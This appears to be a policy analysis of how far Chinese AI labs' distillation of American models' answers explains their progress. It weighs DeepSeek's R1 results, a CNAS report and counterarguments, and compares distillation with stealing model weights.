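In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the replies rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the collected answers hardly covered. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models.

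DeepSeek got much better results in 2025, when it used R1 to train smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's full reasoning. One of these distilled models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics exam, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size using reinforcement learning and none of R1's examples, and it scored only 47.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the distilled model scored 62.1%, R1 scored 71.5% and the reinforcement-learning model scored 55.0%. The distilled model came slightly closer to R1 in mathematics than in science, where a model needs to know more facts.

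How well distillation works depends heavily on the student model. Trained on the same examples, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the mathematics exam, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. This pattern is what Cohen and Levinthal would expect, although size is not quite the same as prior knowledge.

These experiments probably overstate how much capability a lab can take from an American rival. DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could see all its reasoning, whereas American companies usually hide their models' reasoning. The exam questions also have short answers that a program can check. Nobody has published a comparable test for a student model as large as Kimi K3, or for work such as running a long software project.

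### The case that distillation matters a great deal

*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument that these campaigns are a strategic threat. It says that distillation lets Chinese developers improve their models faster than they would alone, because each stage of training builds on the one before. A student model that starts with good examples can solve more practice problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones.

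Some arithmetic shows why this could matter. In DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, a model attempts each question several times and learns nothing if every attempt fails. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

so the model wastes about 85% of the questions. If a teacher's examples first raise its success rate to 20%, the chance is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. The same chips now produce over six times as many useful questions. The benefit shrinks as training proceeds, since a model without the examples also improves, but a lab short of chips will care about it.

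CNAS also argues that the gains spread. Once one Chinese company has absorbed a skill and released the resulting model's weights, others can distill from that model freely. They can do so more thoroughly than the first company could, because anyone with the weights can see every probability the model assigns. This applies outside China too. Thinking Machines learned from Kimi K2.5 this way, so if Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of what it learned may have come back to America.

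The report's evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. CNAS reasons that the campaigns are significant investments by capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, and would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they were not worthwhile. But answers cost little compared with chips, so even a modest gain would justify the campaigns. CNAS also says that even a third of the tokens in Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on examples. A third would be roughly 10 to 20 times as many, but the firms' shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's comes to less than 4 billion tokens.

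CNAS acknowledges that it can't measure how much distillation helps Chinese models. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if outsiders could get the data. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better on technical benchmarks than on abstract puzzles, which might be because technical skills are easier to distill or because the companies care more about them.

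### How much of China's progress does it explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The most direct argument against the official's view is in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from someone at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. According to the post, labs use distilled answers mostly to give a model a start before reinforcement learning, and the large gains come afterwards, from the model's own attempts. A lab could manage without the distilled answers by having its model try each problem many times and training on the attempts that succeeded, though this would take some extra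 computing. DeepSeek has in effect tested this, since reinforcement learning raised V3's mathematics score steeply without any examples of reasoning to copy. The test was imperfect because the web pages in V3's training data included many answers from OpenAI's models, as DeepSeek later acknowledged.

The Zyphra post also compares distillation with American labs' practice of paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In that view, Chinese labs ask Claude because it is cheaper than asking a physicist, but they could hire Chinese physicists if they had to. CNAS had taken the small size of China's expert-data industry as a sign of dependence on American models. Both may be right, since a company can rely heavily on distillation and still have an alternative. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary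 setback, and worse for independent labs than for the big technology companies, which have more data of their own.

Lambert takes a middle position. He thinks 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training, since his institute's Olmo 3 used a set of only 20 billion. He also thinks distillation can help a lot when a lab enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. But he doesn't consider it crucial overall, and expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. He adds that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have contributed to Kimi K3's training.

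K3 has sometimes called itself Claude, which The Free Press article treats as a fingerprint. This is a reasonable sign that Claude's answers were in the training data, but it reveals little about how much they contributed to K3, because a model can pick up a name from a small share of its examples.

The advisory's word "core" therefore seems too strong on the public evidence, although the agencies may know more than they have published. Distillation explains some of how quickly Chinese labs catch up in particular skills. It does not explain the new training methods those labs have published, and they would probably have needed much of the same expertise to use the answers well.

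Distillation does not set a firm ceiling on a model's ability either, because a student model that goes on to practice by itself can surpass its teacher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed otherwise in September, saying "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. The White House has claimed that distilled models fall short of the original, and Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, gives the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example where this no longer held. To stay ahead in every area, a lab that distills would still need advances that the lab it learns from has not made.

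### Answers or weights?

Someone who steals weights gets the whole model, including abilities they never thought to ask about, while someone who collects answers learns mainly about whatever the prompts covered. The Berkeley student models suggest that little else may transfer. Companies can also tamper with the answers. The September advisory recommends that they subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, who would then have to work out which answers to trust.

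Distilling a model's answers has some advantages over stealing its weights. The lab can switch to a newer model as soon as it is released, while stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillation also puts the skills into a model that the lab built itself, for its own chips, and knows how to improve, so the lab doesn't have to decipher another lab's architecture or hide a stolen file.

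Distillation lowers the value of stealing a model that is already on sale, because a thief can buy the model's answers cheaply and train on them to narrow the gap. By the earlier calculation, the value of stolen weights is half the square of the gap in months. The weights of the best public model are therefore worth about 40 to a thief nine months behind, but 18 if distillation keeps the thief only six months behind.

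They do much less to replace a model that nobody can buy. In the earlier example of an internal model that gains the thief ten months, the same calculation gives 50. Anthropic warned in its letter about Alibaba that distillation would speed up China's progress toward the abilities of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had given only selected organizations access to that model, so Alibaba's accounts were presumably used to query weaker ones.

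Skill at distillation also makes stolen weights more useful. A thief who runs the stolen model as a teacher can read its hidden reasoning, see its probabilities for every token and have it grade as many of the student's attempts as the thief has chips to process, with no company watching or altering the replies. The thief could then transfer some of a huge model's ability to a smaller one that is cheap enough to serve to millions of people, and the smaller model would keep that ability after the stolen one went out of date. The six companies in the advisory have had about two years of practice at these techniques, if the agencies are right about when the campaigns began.
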